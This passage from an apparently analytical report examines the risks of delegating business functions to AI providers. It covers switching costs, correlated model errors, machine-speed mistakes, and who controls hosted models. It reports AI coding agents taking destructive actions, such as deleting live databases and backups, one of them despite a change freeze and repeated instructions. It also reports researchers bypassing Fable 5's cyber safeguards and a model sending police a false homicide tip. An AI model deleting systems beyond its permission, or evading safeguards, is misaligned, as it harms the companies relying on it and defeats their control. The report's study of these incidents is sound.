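In their worked example, the system causes harm with a probability of 60% if the provider makes no effort. An effort of *e* reduces the probability to 0.6 − *e*. The switching cost *s* reduces the value of evidence to 1/(1 + *s*) of what it would be to a customer who could leave freely. The customer's monitoring, *m*, and the provider's effort then have to satisfy two equations:

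*m* = (0.6 − *e*) × exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *s*)

*e* = 1 − exp(−0.2 − *m*) / (1 + *m*)

Here exp is the exponential function, and exp(−0.2 − *m*) is the chance that a fault leaves no usable evidence. The 0.2 represents the documentation the provider must always supply. In the first equation, the customer monitors more when the system is more dangerous and when evidence is worth more. In the second, the provider makes more effort when faults are more likely to be discovered. The second equation also includes the effect of safety on monitoring: a safer system attracts less of it, which gives the provider another reason to fix faults.

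When *s* is 9, evidence is worth a tenth of its full value and the probability of harm is 37%. When *s* is 1, evidence is worth half its full value and the probability falls to 27%. Setting *s* to zero in the same equations gives about 21%, so even a customer that could leave freely would tolerate a substantial risk of harm, because monitoring is still expensive. In this model, independent audits can eliminate the harm at any switching cost if they add enough to the provider's expected penalties.

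Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration, and their model has only one provider, with no competitors. The model supports the claim that products get worse when leaving is expensive for customers, but it doesn't establish how much worse. It also suggests that a provider can meet every documentation requirement while its customers become steadily less likely to catch its mistakes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

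In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, both built on one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order that cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

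Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it apologized to customers and said its other models would remain available. It also objected to the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

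Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security and technology industries. Many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defenses, and the withdrawal cut that work short. On June 14, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the ban. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it.

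On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a select group, which *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the withdrawal. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had no separate supply and had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services too.

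Fable 5 was slightly different when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days needed to test it again.

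The withdrawal did not visibly drive customers away from Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put the share of US businesses paying Anthropic at 43.5% in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. That figure counts any business that paid Anthropic, so it would not fall if a company kept its subscription but moved half its work to OpenAI.

The episode was also a rather mild test. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for anyone to have handed it a function, and customers could go back to the Anthropic models they had used the week before. Even in August, Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, far less than the cheaper Opus 4.8, according to Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models*. Losing Opus 4.8 without notice would have hurt many more companies.

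Customers who wanted the most advanced model from a rival had a harder time. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers, after a request from the US government. The two leading labs' newest models were therefore off limits to most customers in the same week, for related reasons. Market shares do not capture this risk because they count Anthropic and OpenAI as separate suppliers, even though both were exposed to intervention by the US government.

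Akimitsu's figures show how common that weak point is. An index of concentration among the organizations that develop the leading models was about 490 in 2025, which is very low. When Akimitsu grouped the same kind of data by country, the score was about 5,539 in 2026, up from about 2,977 in 2023, because nearly all the developers are in the United States or China. A company that spreads its work across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is still exposed to a single government, that of the United States.

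*Total Recall*, a commentary by the technology research and advisory firm Forrester, recommended that customers make it possible to reroute work between providers, test fallback models before they need them, and list every process that depends on one particular model. It also suggested running some models locally and considering providers in other regions as a backup. Those providers could also become unavailable, since China has reportedly considered cutting off foreign access to its most powerful models. An open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded is safer from such a cutoff, because nobody can easily take it back.

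Competing providers also depend on the same equipment suppliers. Akimitsu estimates that one company, TSMC, does 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, and that a single firm supplies about 86% of the chips. If providers lost one of these suppliers, models already running on installed machines would keep working, but every provider would be short of new capacity at once. Rivals might then have no room for a failing provider's customers.

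### Whether rivals make the same mistakes

Even if a rival is available, affordable and has spare capacity, a customer that wants to leave because its AI system makes too many errors needs the rival's system to make fewer errors, or at least different ones. A customer that keeps its provider and uses a second model to check the work has the same need.

If two models each get a share *p* of cases wrong, the share that both get wrong is

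*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models fail on exactly the same cases. With an error rate of 10%, independent models both fail in 0.1² = 1% of cases. If *ρ* is 0.6, they both fail in 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.4% of cases.

Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices and the first model gets 1,000 of them wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the second model gets only 100 of those 1,000 wrong. If *ρ* is 0.6, it gets 640 wrong, and the company loses most of the protection it expected from the second model.

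*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a résumé-screening task. In one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same provider, or with similar designs, had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and designs differed. This is a problem for customers looking for a replacement, who will usually want one of the most accurate models.

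When two models get the same invoice wrong, it is worse if they give the same wrong answer. If one model reads an invoice as $4,100 and the other reads it as $1,400, the disagreement alerts somebody, even though both may be wrong. If both wrongly read $4,100, the invoice goes through. If the 60% applied to the 640 invoices that both models get wrong, they would give the same wrong answer on 384 of them, and comparing their answers would not reveal those errors.

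A 2026 study of forecasting found even stronger correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, on 568 questions. Some of the models were fairly old, so current ones might do better or worse. Forecasters also share errors for a reason that has little to do with AI. If two excellent forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both miss by the same amount, and neither has made a mistake the other could have corrected.

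*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* raises a general version of this objection. A claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline, which is the amount of agreement expected from independent models, and different baselines can lead to very different conclusions. For example, a baseline may or may not allow for some questions being harder than others.

In the invoice example, suppose that about 1,560 of the 10,000 invoices are hard. Each model gets 64% of the hard ones wrong, independently of the other, and makes no errors on the rest. Each then makes about 1,000 errors, and they share about 640, as they did when *ρ* was 0.6. The models' errors are strongly correlated across all 10,000 invoices but independent once difficulty is taken into account.

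How the company should handle the 640 invoices that both AI systems got wrong depends on why they are hard. If the scans are illegible, a vendor's clerks would struggle too, and the company should ask its customers for better invoices. If an unusual layout confuses models trained on similar data, a person would catch most of the errors, but another AI provider would catch few. The most useful baseline is therefore how often competent people get the same cases wrong. Comparing models with each other cannot provide that baseline. It also cannot show that competing vendors are any more independent of one another than the models are, since the vendors' staff may well have learned from the same manuals.

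A company can measure the overlap in errors on its own records before it relies on a second supplier. Suppose two models each get 30 of 3,000 old payslips wrong, and 15 of those payslips are the same. The correlation between their errors is about 0.5. Checking one model with the other would leave up to 15 errors undetected, whereas independent models would on average leave fewer than one. If a payroll clerk gets 12 of those 15 payslips right, the company also learns that the clerk is a better check on either model than the other model is.

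## What changes when the work is done at machine speed

A company can take as long as it likes to compare two AI systems on old payslips, but once one of them is doing the work, the company has to catch mistakes while the system goes on making them. Clients of outsourcing firms typically rely on a monthly report, a sample of finished work and a quarterly meeting with the vendor. That routine works tolerably well because people work slowly. A clerk who misreads a tax rule on the 3rd can get only a limited number of invoices wrong before the report arrives on the 30th, and a colleague may well notice the mistake first.

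### Errors before discovery

A simple relation shows how much depends on pace:

errors before discovery = volume per day × share wrong × days to detection

Suppose a vendor handles 400 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong. If the client finds out after 10 working days, it has 40 invoices to correct. An AI system that handled 40,000 a day with the same error rate would leave the client with 4,000 to correct. To hold the total to 40, the client would have to discover the problem within a tenth of a working day, or about 48 minutes.

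Speed also weakens sampling. Suppose staff check *n* invoices a day, picked at random from a daily volume of *V*, and a share *p* are wrong. On average they have to check 1/*p* invoices to find a wrong one, which takes 1/(*np*) days. Meanwhile the delegate makes *Vp* errors a day, so the total by then is

*Vp* × 1/(*np*) = *V*/*n*.

With 20 checks a day, a delegate that handles 400 invoices a day makes 20 errors on average before one is caught, and a delegate that handles 40,000 makes 2,000. These totals don't depend on the error rate, because a more accurate delegate makes fewer errors a day but takes longer to get caught. To be as safe as before, the client has to check the same share of invoices, which now means 2,000 a day.

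A quarterly audit could easily miss the change. A random sample of 300 invoices estimates the error rate about as precisely whether the quarter had 26,000 invoices or 2.6 million. The auditor would report an error rate of roughly 1% in both cases, although the client with 2.6 million invoices has a hundred times as many wrong ones.

The relation assumes that the errors stop on the day somebody discovers them, which may be optimistic. It also leaves out the cost of correcting them. An AI system may have an advantage here, because the thousands of consistent errors that Spinellis warns about may all need the same correction. If one misread tax rule caused all 4,000 errors, the company can find them with a search and fix them together, provided the money has not gone out.

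### When demand limits the volume

Processing bills faster doesn't increase the number a company receives. If its suppliers send 400 a day, an AI system might finish them by 9:05 a.m. and have no more to process until the next day. With the same error rate as a vendor and the same 10 days to detection, the company still has 40 errors, each made a few hours earlier than it would have been with the vendor.

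Payroll has a similar cap. A company with 2,000 employees needs 2,000 payslips a month, so a 1% error rate means 20 are wrong. A vendor that spreads the work over 10 days will have made about four of those errors by the end of the second day, when someone might still catch the cause. An AI system will have made all 20 before anyone looks. But if it finishes 10 days before payday, the company can hold the payments until then while staff check the results.

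Other functions have no such cap, or a very high one. A trading system can place orders until it runs out of capital or the exchange cuts it off. A system that emails customers can send a million messages almost as cheaply as a thousand, and the sender can't reliably recall them. A coding system can keep proposing changes as long as someone pays for the computing. Spinellis adds that cheap, effective agents tempt managers to delegate work that wasn't worth doing before, which raises the volume further.

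Demand limits the volume of work only while the system works properly. If payroll software keeps repeating the same payment to 2,000 employees, the number of employees no longer limits the damage. A fault of this kind nearly destroyed a stockbroking firm in 2012.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled roughly 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight's software turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

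Knight had just installed new code on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares and signaled this code to stop, but it never retested the code. On August 1, 2012, a setting on the new orders activated the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the signal to stop.

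The malfunction left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, lagged during heavy trading and could not stop orders. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have acted almost immediately.

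Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to malfunction too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight's formal oversight was about as frequent as that of an outsourcing contract. A compliance analyst reviewed the work on controls twice a year, and the chief executive signed a certificate once a year. None of the reviews covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. After a mix-up with test data cost it nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight made changes to prevent only that particular mistake. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

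Knight's router was ordinary software, so the case is not evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. But it shows that noticing a fault quickly may not be enough, because senior staff saw the positions as trading opened and Knight still lost a very large sum. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Human checking would have been fast enough only before the system started.

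### What happened to checking when output doubled

Software development offers better evidence about everyday work, because companies record each code change and who reviewed it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of at least about 50% to AI, but could not determine how much of the rest it caused.

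The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on much of the reviewing and covered about 84% of pull requests by the end.

The number of pull requests without human review rose even more than these percentages, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as at the start.

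The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If fewer people read the code, some faults may take longer to surface, so the days to detection in the formula may have increased while the volume tripled. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of fairly new code, so other companies may find the transition harder.

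Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but fewer than 30% of those from developers running fleets of AI agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, people had reviewed only about 50% of those developers' pull requests, so the agents explain only part of the gap.

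Much of the extra code never reaches a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted AI autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent recorded 180% more sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

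Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and later human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero means that it can't at all. In a simplified version with equal weights, final output is

(½*a*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

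where *a* is the amount of code, *h* is human effort, and both start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

The slow human steps therefore limit errors as well as output. A manager who wants the rest of the gain will be tempted to remove them, and the company that He and colleagues studied began approving some changes automatically. Where human approval becomes a formality, reviewers may also lose the skill to judge what they approve.

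### When AI agents damage company systems

One command can delete a database, so the company needs to know whether it can stop such a command in time and, if not, whether it can undo the damage. This matters far more than how many errors the system makes per day.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of incidents and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that these counts cannot show how often agents fail. In one recorded case, from July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live company database, although the company had frozen all changes and had repeatedly told the agent not to make any.

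People have very little time to intervene when an AI agent works at machine speed. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). It also deleted the company's backups (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). In another alleged case, Claude Code removed a developer's files at about 466 a second (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

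An AI agent can do damage far faster than anyone can repair it, if repair is possible at all. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let an AI coding tool called Kiro change a system that customers used. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Reuters in February 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. The agent reported the mistake itself, so people learned of it promptly, but backups restored only part of the data.

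A Swedish reality competition apparently lost even more. An agent reportedly deleted the final cut of its entire upcoming season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The backups also failed, and the makers have to redo months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

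Amazon disputes that AI was to blame for its outage. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the outage affected one service in one of its two regions in mainland China.

An agent can go from a bad idea to the command in seconds, while a person may hesitate or ask a colleague before deleting a system, even though, as Amazon points out, a person can delete it just as quickly. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. This slows the work to a human pace where a mistake would do the most damage, and it resembles the double-check that Knight lacked.

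Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, looked at when people noticed. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents.

| When the user noticed a problem | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| While it was under way | 9 |
| Afterwards, but before it had further effects | 5 |
| Only after it had done damage | 16 |

The zero means little because Yan selected episodes in which something had already gone wrong. A user who stopped the agent beforehand would have had little to report. The more informative finding is that over half of the users noticed only after the damage. Stopping the agent often prevented its next step but left files that the user couldn't trust.

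When an error is discovered late, the backups may also be corrupted. In one of Yan's cases, a corrupted file had reached both the version history and the backups before anyone noticed. A company that keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a fault after 40 may have no clean copy left. Such delays happen with errors that don't visibly break anything. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false homicide tip that one of its models had sent to the police.

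Coding agents have their own undo features, but these often fail to restore everything. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 128 public reports of people using such features in real work. Recovery failed in 45 cases and was only partial in 54, so it fully succeeded in at most 29, fewer than a quarter. For example, a user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. People whose recovery worked perfectly have less reason to post about it, so the true success rate is probably higher.

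### Rebuilding a system in 11 days

Fast agents can also run tests after every change and redo lost work for much less than a vendor would charge. Jarred Sumner did this on a large scale in May 2026 with Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript code. He used about 50 automated workflows of AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun.

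Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the agents translated 535,496 lines and got the result to pass all of Bun's tests in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand, and that his team would never have attempted it that way. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has a stake in the project looking successful.

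Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. The final change added just over a million lines. Someone who read 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 250 working days to read it. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on faster checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the first full draft at about two days, after which the agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

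They then ran Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old version and the new one. Sumner skipped or deleted none of them. He had also started with only three of the 1,448 files, and he was watching when he started the agents on the rest. Within about two minutes the agents were interfering with one another's work, and he had the instructions changed.

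The port still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, a million checks had missed a temporary number that the agents left in place of the real one. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs found in the old one.

If companies can rebuild software this cheaply, they should find it easier to leave a supplier. For example, if AI cut the payroll client's switching cost from $400,000 to $100,000, the most its vendor could overcharge would also fall by $300,000.

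But Sumner's team owned the old code, had excellent tests and knew the program well. A company leaving a payroll vendor may not own the software, and the vendor's staff may be the only people who remember why a particular bonus rule exists. If the company tested a replacement against old payslips that contained the vendor's uncorrected mistakes, the new system would have to reproduce those mistakes to pass.

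Sumner argues that his team can maintain the new Bun because the agents translated it so literally that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust. This is plausible, but it depends on the team having already understood the old program. If nobody had, the 11 days of work would have produced a new program that nobody understood, and the company might have needed the AI provider's help with every later repair. Fast rebuilding therefore makes leaving a vendor easier mainly for companies that still have the expertise to say what the system should do. A company without that expertise would do better to start by writing tests while the old system still works and someone at the vendor can explain the odd results.

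## Who controls an AI system that works inside the firm

A company that still has this expertise can change vendors, or it can take the work back and have an AI system do it under the company's own managers. A vendor usually does the work elsewhere and sends back the results, whereas an AI system can have much the same access to files and software as a member of staff. This resembles outsourcing in reverse, except that the company rarely owns the model, so it may get the work back without getting control of the system that does it.

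### When work becomes cheaper to do in-house

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model this decision for legal services. Suppose a company has to review *q* supply contracts a year. An outside law firm charges a price *p* for each one. Reviewing them in-house costs *c* each, plus a fixed amount *F* a year to maintain the necessary knowledge, oversight and coordination. The law firm costs *qp* in total and the in-house team costs *F* + *qc*, so the company saves money by doing the work itself once the number of contracts exceeds

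*q*\* = *F*/(*p* − *c*).

AI can lower all three costs, as in this example:

| Situation | *F* | *c* | *p* | Threshold (contracts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | $100 | $500 | 500 |
| The company uses AI | $120,000 | $50 | $500 | 267 |
| The law firm also uses AI and cuts its price | $120,000 | $50 | $200 | 800 |

A company with 300 contracts a year would send them out in the first situation, take them back in the second and send them out again in the third. The outcome depends heavily on how much of their savings the outside firms pass on.

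It also depends on how much checking is done, since the $50 can pay for very little of a lawyer's time to read what the AI system produced. If a lawyer spends $200 of time on each contract, *c* becomes $250 and the threshold in the second situation rises from 267 to 480, almost back to its original level.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, describe another reason for firms to use outside suppliers. An AI agent can find specialist services, divide a job among them and follow their progress, which makes markets cheaper to use. By Coase's reasoning, firms should then buy more and make less. Hydari and Muzaffar expect this where results are easy to check and a supplier can take responsibility for them. For example, a company might pay a supplier to extract figures from its invoices but keep final approval of its accounts, which somebody has to be able to defend.

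### What has come back so far

The clearest change has come from individuals. For nearly two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in between 9.5% and 12.1% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. That share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts and estimated a relative rise of 6.6 percentage points, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend. The rise was concentrated in cases where someone has to write a complaint, which AI makes much easier. Some of these people might not have sued without AI, so lawyers did not necessarily lose the work, and household spending on legal services did not fall.

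Companies have moved less. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal industry, mostly for client companies, rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but was only 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster did not hire noticeably more in-house lawyers. This is weak evidence about the present, because the data stop in 2024 and count people rather than work. A legal department can take work back without hiring anyone if its existing lawyers review more contracts.

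The reliability of legal AI may be part of the explanation. In October 2026 the best model met every requirement on about a quarter of the tasks in Harvey's benchmark, up from about 7% in May. In a separate run, a model met about 83% of the individual requirements. These results are compatible because a model with an 83% chance of meeting each of eight independent requirements would meet all eight only about 23% of the time. A company that needs the whole contract to be right therefore still has to pay for checking it.

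Companies seem to be moving work between law firms. In 2025, revenue at the 100 largest US firms grew 13%, while billable hours at the 50 of them with available data rose only 0.1%. Midsize firms' hours grew roughly 5% in the second half of the year. Zhang and colleagues note that clients were already shifting routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI, so they do not attribute the change to AI.

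This shift can make outside prices misleading. A firm that bills 100 hours at $1,000 and 100 at $600 charges $800 on average. If half the cheaper hours go to a rival, its average rises to about $867, though it has raised no prices. A company that watches only its usual firm's average rate could conclude that outside work is getting more expensive when another firm would now do the same work for less.

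Evidence on whether organizations are replacing purchased software with their own is also mixed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organization had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make a substitute with coding agents. But in a separate survey of developers, only 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing paid vendors. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own teams.

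Software that US firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% of their software investment in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while packaged software's share rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. These statistics value in-house software by what its developers earn, so they would not show an increase if a team built twice as much for the same pay. Together, the figures suggest that companies are skipping some purchases but not abandoning their software vendors.

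One reason is that writing the code is only part of the cost. Malo and colleagues list the others, including testing, moving data, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. Suppose a company pays $80,000 over three years for a piece of software, including the cost of connecting and administering it. Building a replacement might cost:

- $20,000 to write the code
- $10,000 to test it
- $6,000 to move the data
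- $36,000 to host and maintain it
- $10,000 for a 5% chance of a failure that costs $200,000

The total is $82,000, so buying is slightly cheaper. If AI halves the cost of writing the code, building becomes cheaper at $72,000. But even if the code were free, building would cost $62,000, about three quarters of the original amount.

Klotz expects companies to build mainly simple internal tools and custom applications that set them apart from competitors. He thinks they will keep buying regulated software and systems they cannot operate without, such as a bank's core system. Vendors of such software already have certifications and a record of compliance, and a company that builds its own software bears the consequences of any failure.

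### Directing the work without owning the model

Before AI, a company that developed its own software controlled both the code and the people who wrote it. A company that uses AI to bring development back in-house, Klotz argues, owns the code but depends on an outside provider to produce it, which makes in-house development a hybrid of making and buying. The provider charges by use, so its prices affect the cost of every change to the software. It may also see the company's requirements, source code and business logic, which is more than an ordinary hosting company learns.

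How much this matters depends on whether AI writes the software or does the work itself. Malo and colleagues point out that software written with AI need not use AI when it runs. If a company has AI write a conventional payroll program, the program will keep calculating wages after the provider withdraws the model, although the company may need help with the next tax change. If an AI agent handles payroll directly each month, the work stops when the model becomes unavailable. Having AI write ordinary software is therefore a good way to keep more control over a function with stable rules.

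Many functions need judgment that ordinary software cannot supply, so the firm has to keep using the model. Most companies use a hosted model, which runs on machines its provider controls and is reached over a network. A manager can direct it day to day much as she would an employee. For example, she can tell it to handle overtime differently without negotiating a contract amendment, as she might have to with a vendor. But the provider keeps the residual control rights over the model, so it decides what happens in cases the contract leaves open. It can retrain the model, restrict what it does, or retire it.

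Suppose a provider announces in November that it will retire a model in 60 days, and the contract does not cover retirement. A company that uses the model for payroll then has to test a replacement during its year-end tax work. This can happen even if the provider has no wish to exploit anyone, because it has thousands of customers and cannot plan around each one's calendar. A payroll vendor with 20 clients, by contrast, would know not to change systems in January.

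Customers can get more of these rights by using the model through their own account with a cloud company, or by running an open-weight model themselves. The table compares the usual arrangements, but individual contracts differ.

| Right | Hosted model | Model in the customer's cloud account | Open-weight model on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the daily work | Customer | Customer | Customer |
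| Forbid certain uses | Provider, through training, filters and contract terms | Provider, through training and contract terms; the cloud company may add filters | Developer, through training and the license, but the customer can retrain the model |
| See the customer's requests | Provider, within the limits of the contract | Cloud company, within the limits of the contract; often not the provider | Customer only |
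| Change the model's trained behavior | Provider; the customer sometimes has limited options | Provider; the customer sometimes has limited options | Customer, if it has the specialists |
| Keep an old version | Only until the provider retires it | Only until the provider or the cloud company retires it | As long as the customer wants |
| Cut off access | Provider | Provider or cloud company | Nobody outside, in practice |
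| Decide what the next version will be like | Provider | Provider | Developer, which may not publish one |

A cloud account gives the customer more privacy than control. In June 2026, customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud company lost access along with everyone else. An open-weight model gives the customer most of the rights, but the customer then needs machines and specialists to run it and has no say in the next version. Klotz points out that such models lag behind the leading commercial ones. Nobody can take the customer's copy away, but it loses value each year if competitors move to better models.

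Hart's theory helps explain why providers keep these rights. Under the theory, the side whose investment matters most should own the asset, and no single customer invests nearly as much in a model as the company that trains it. The theory also predicts that a customer that might lose a model at short notice has less reason to spend months adapting its work to that model, even where the effort would be worthwhile.

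A company can also lose track of its own rules. In an ordinary payroll or claims system, rules have owners, records of changes and approval steps. When an AI agent takes over, staff may instead write the rules into its instructions, for example telling it to send claims above $5,000 to a manager but go easier on long-standing customers. Hydari and Muzaffar call the resulting burden "rule debt". If 30 teams each do this, nobody may know which rules are in force, who changed them or whether they agree with official policy. The company has to sort this out eventually. Running an open-weight model would not help, because the company lost control through its own practices rather than to a vendor.

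### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over military use brought the question of who controls an AI model before two US courts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions Anthropic made for national security work. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

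In late 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On February 27, 2026, the day of a Pentagon deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive systems. It warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation.

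Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that reasoning on August 27 in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or see the Pentagon's requests. The model does not change by itself, and upgrading it means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test first.

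The ordinary commercial version of Claude limits what users can do through training, safeguards that can intervene during use, and a usage policy. The safeguards on Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic's ban on the two disputed uses was only a contract term, which it had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon therefore had far more control than an ordinary customer of a hosted model.

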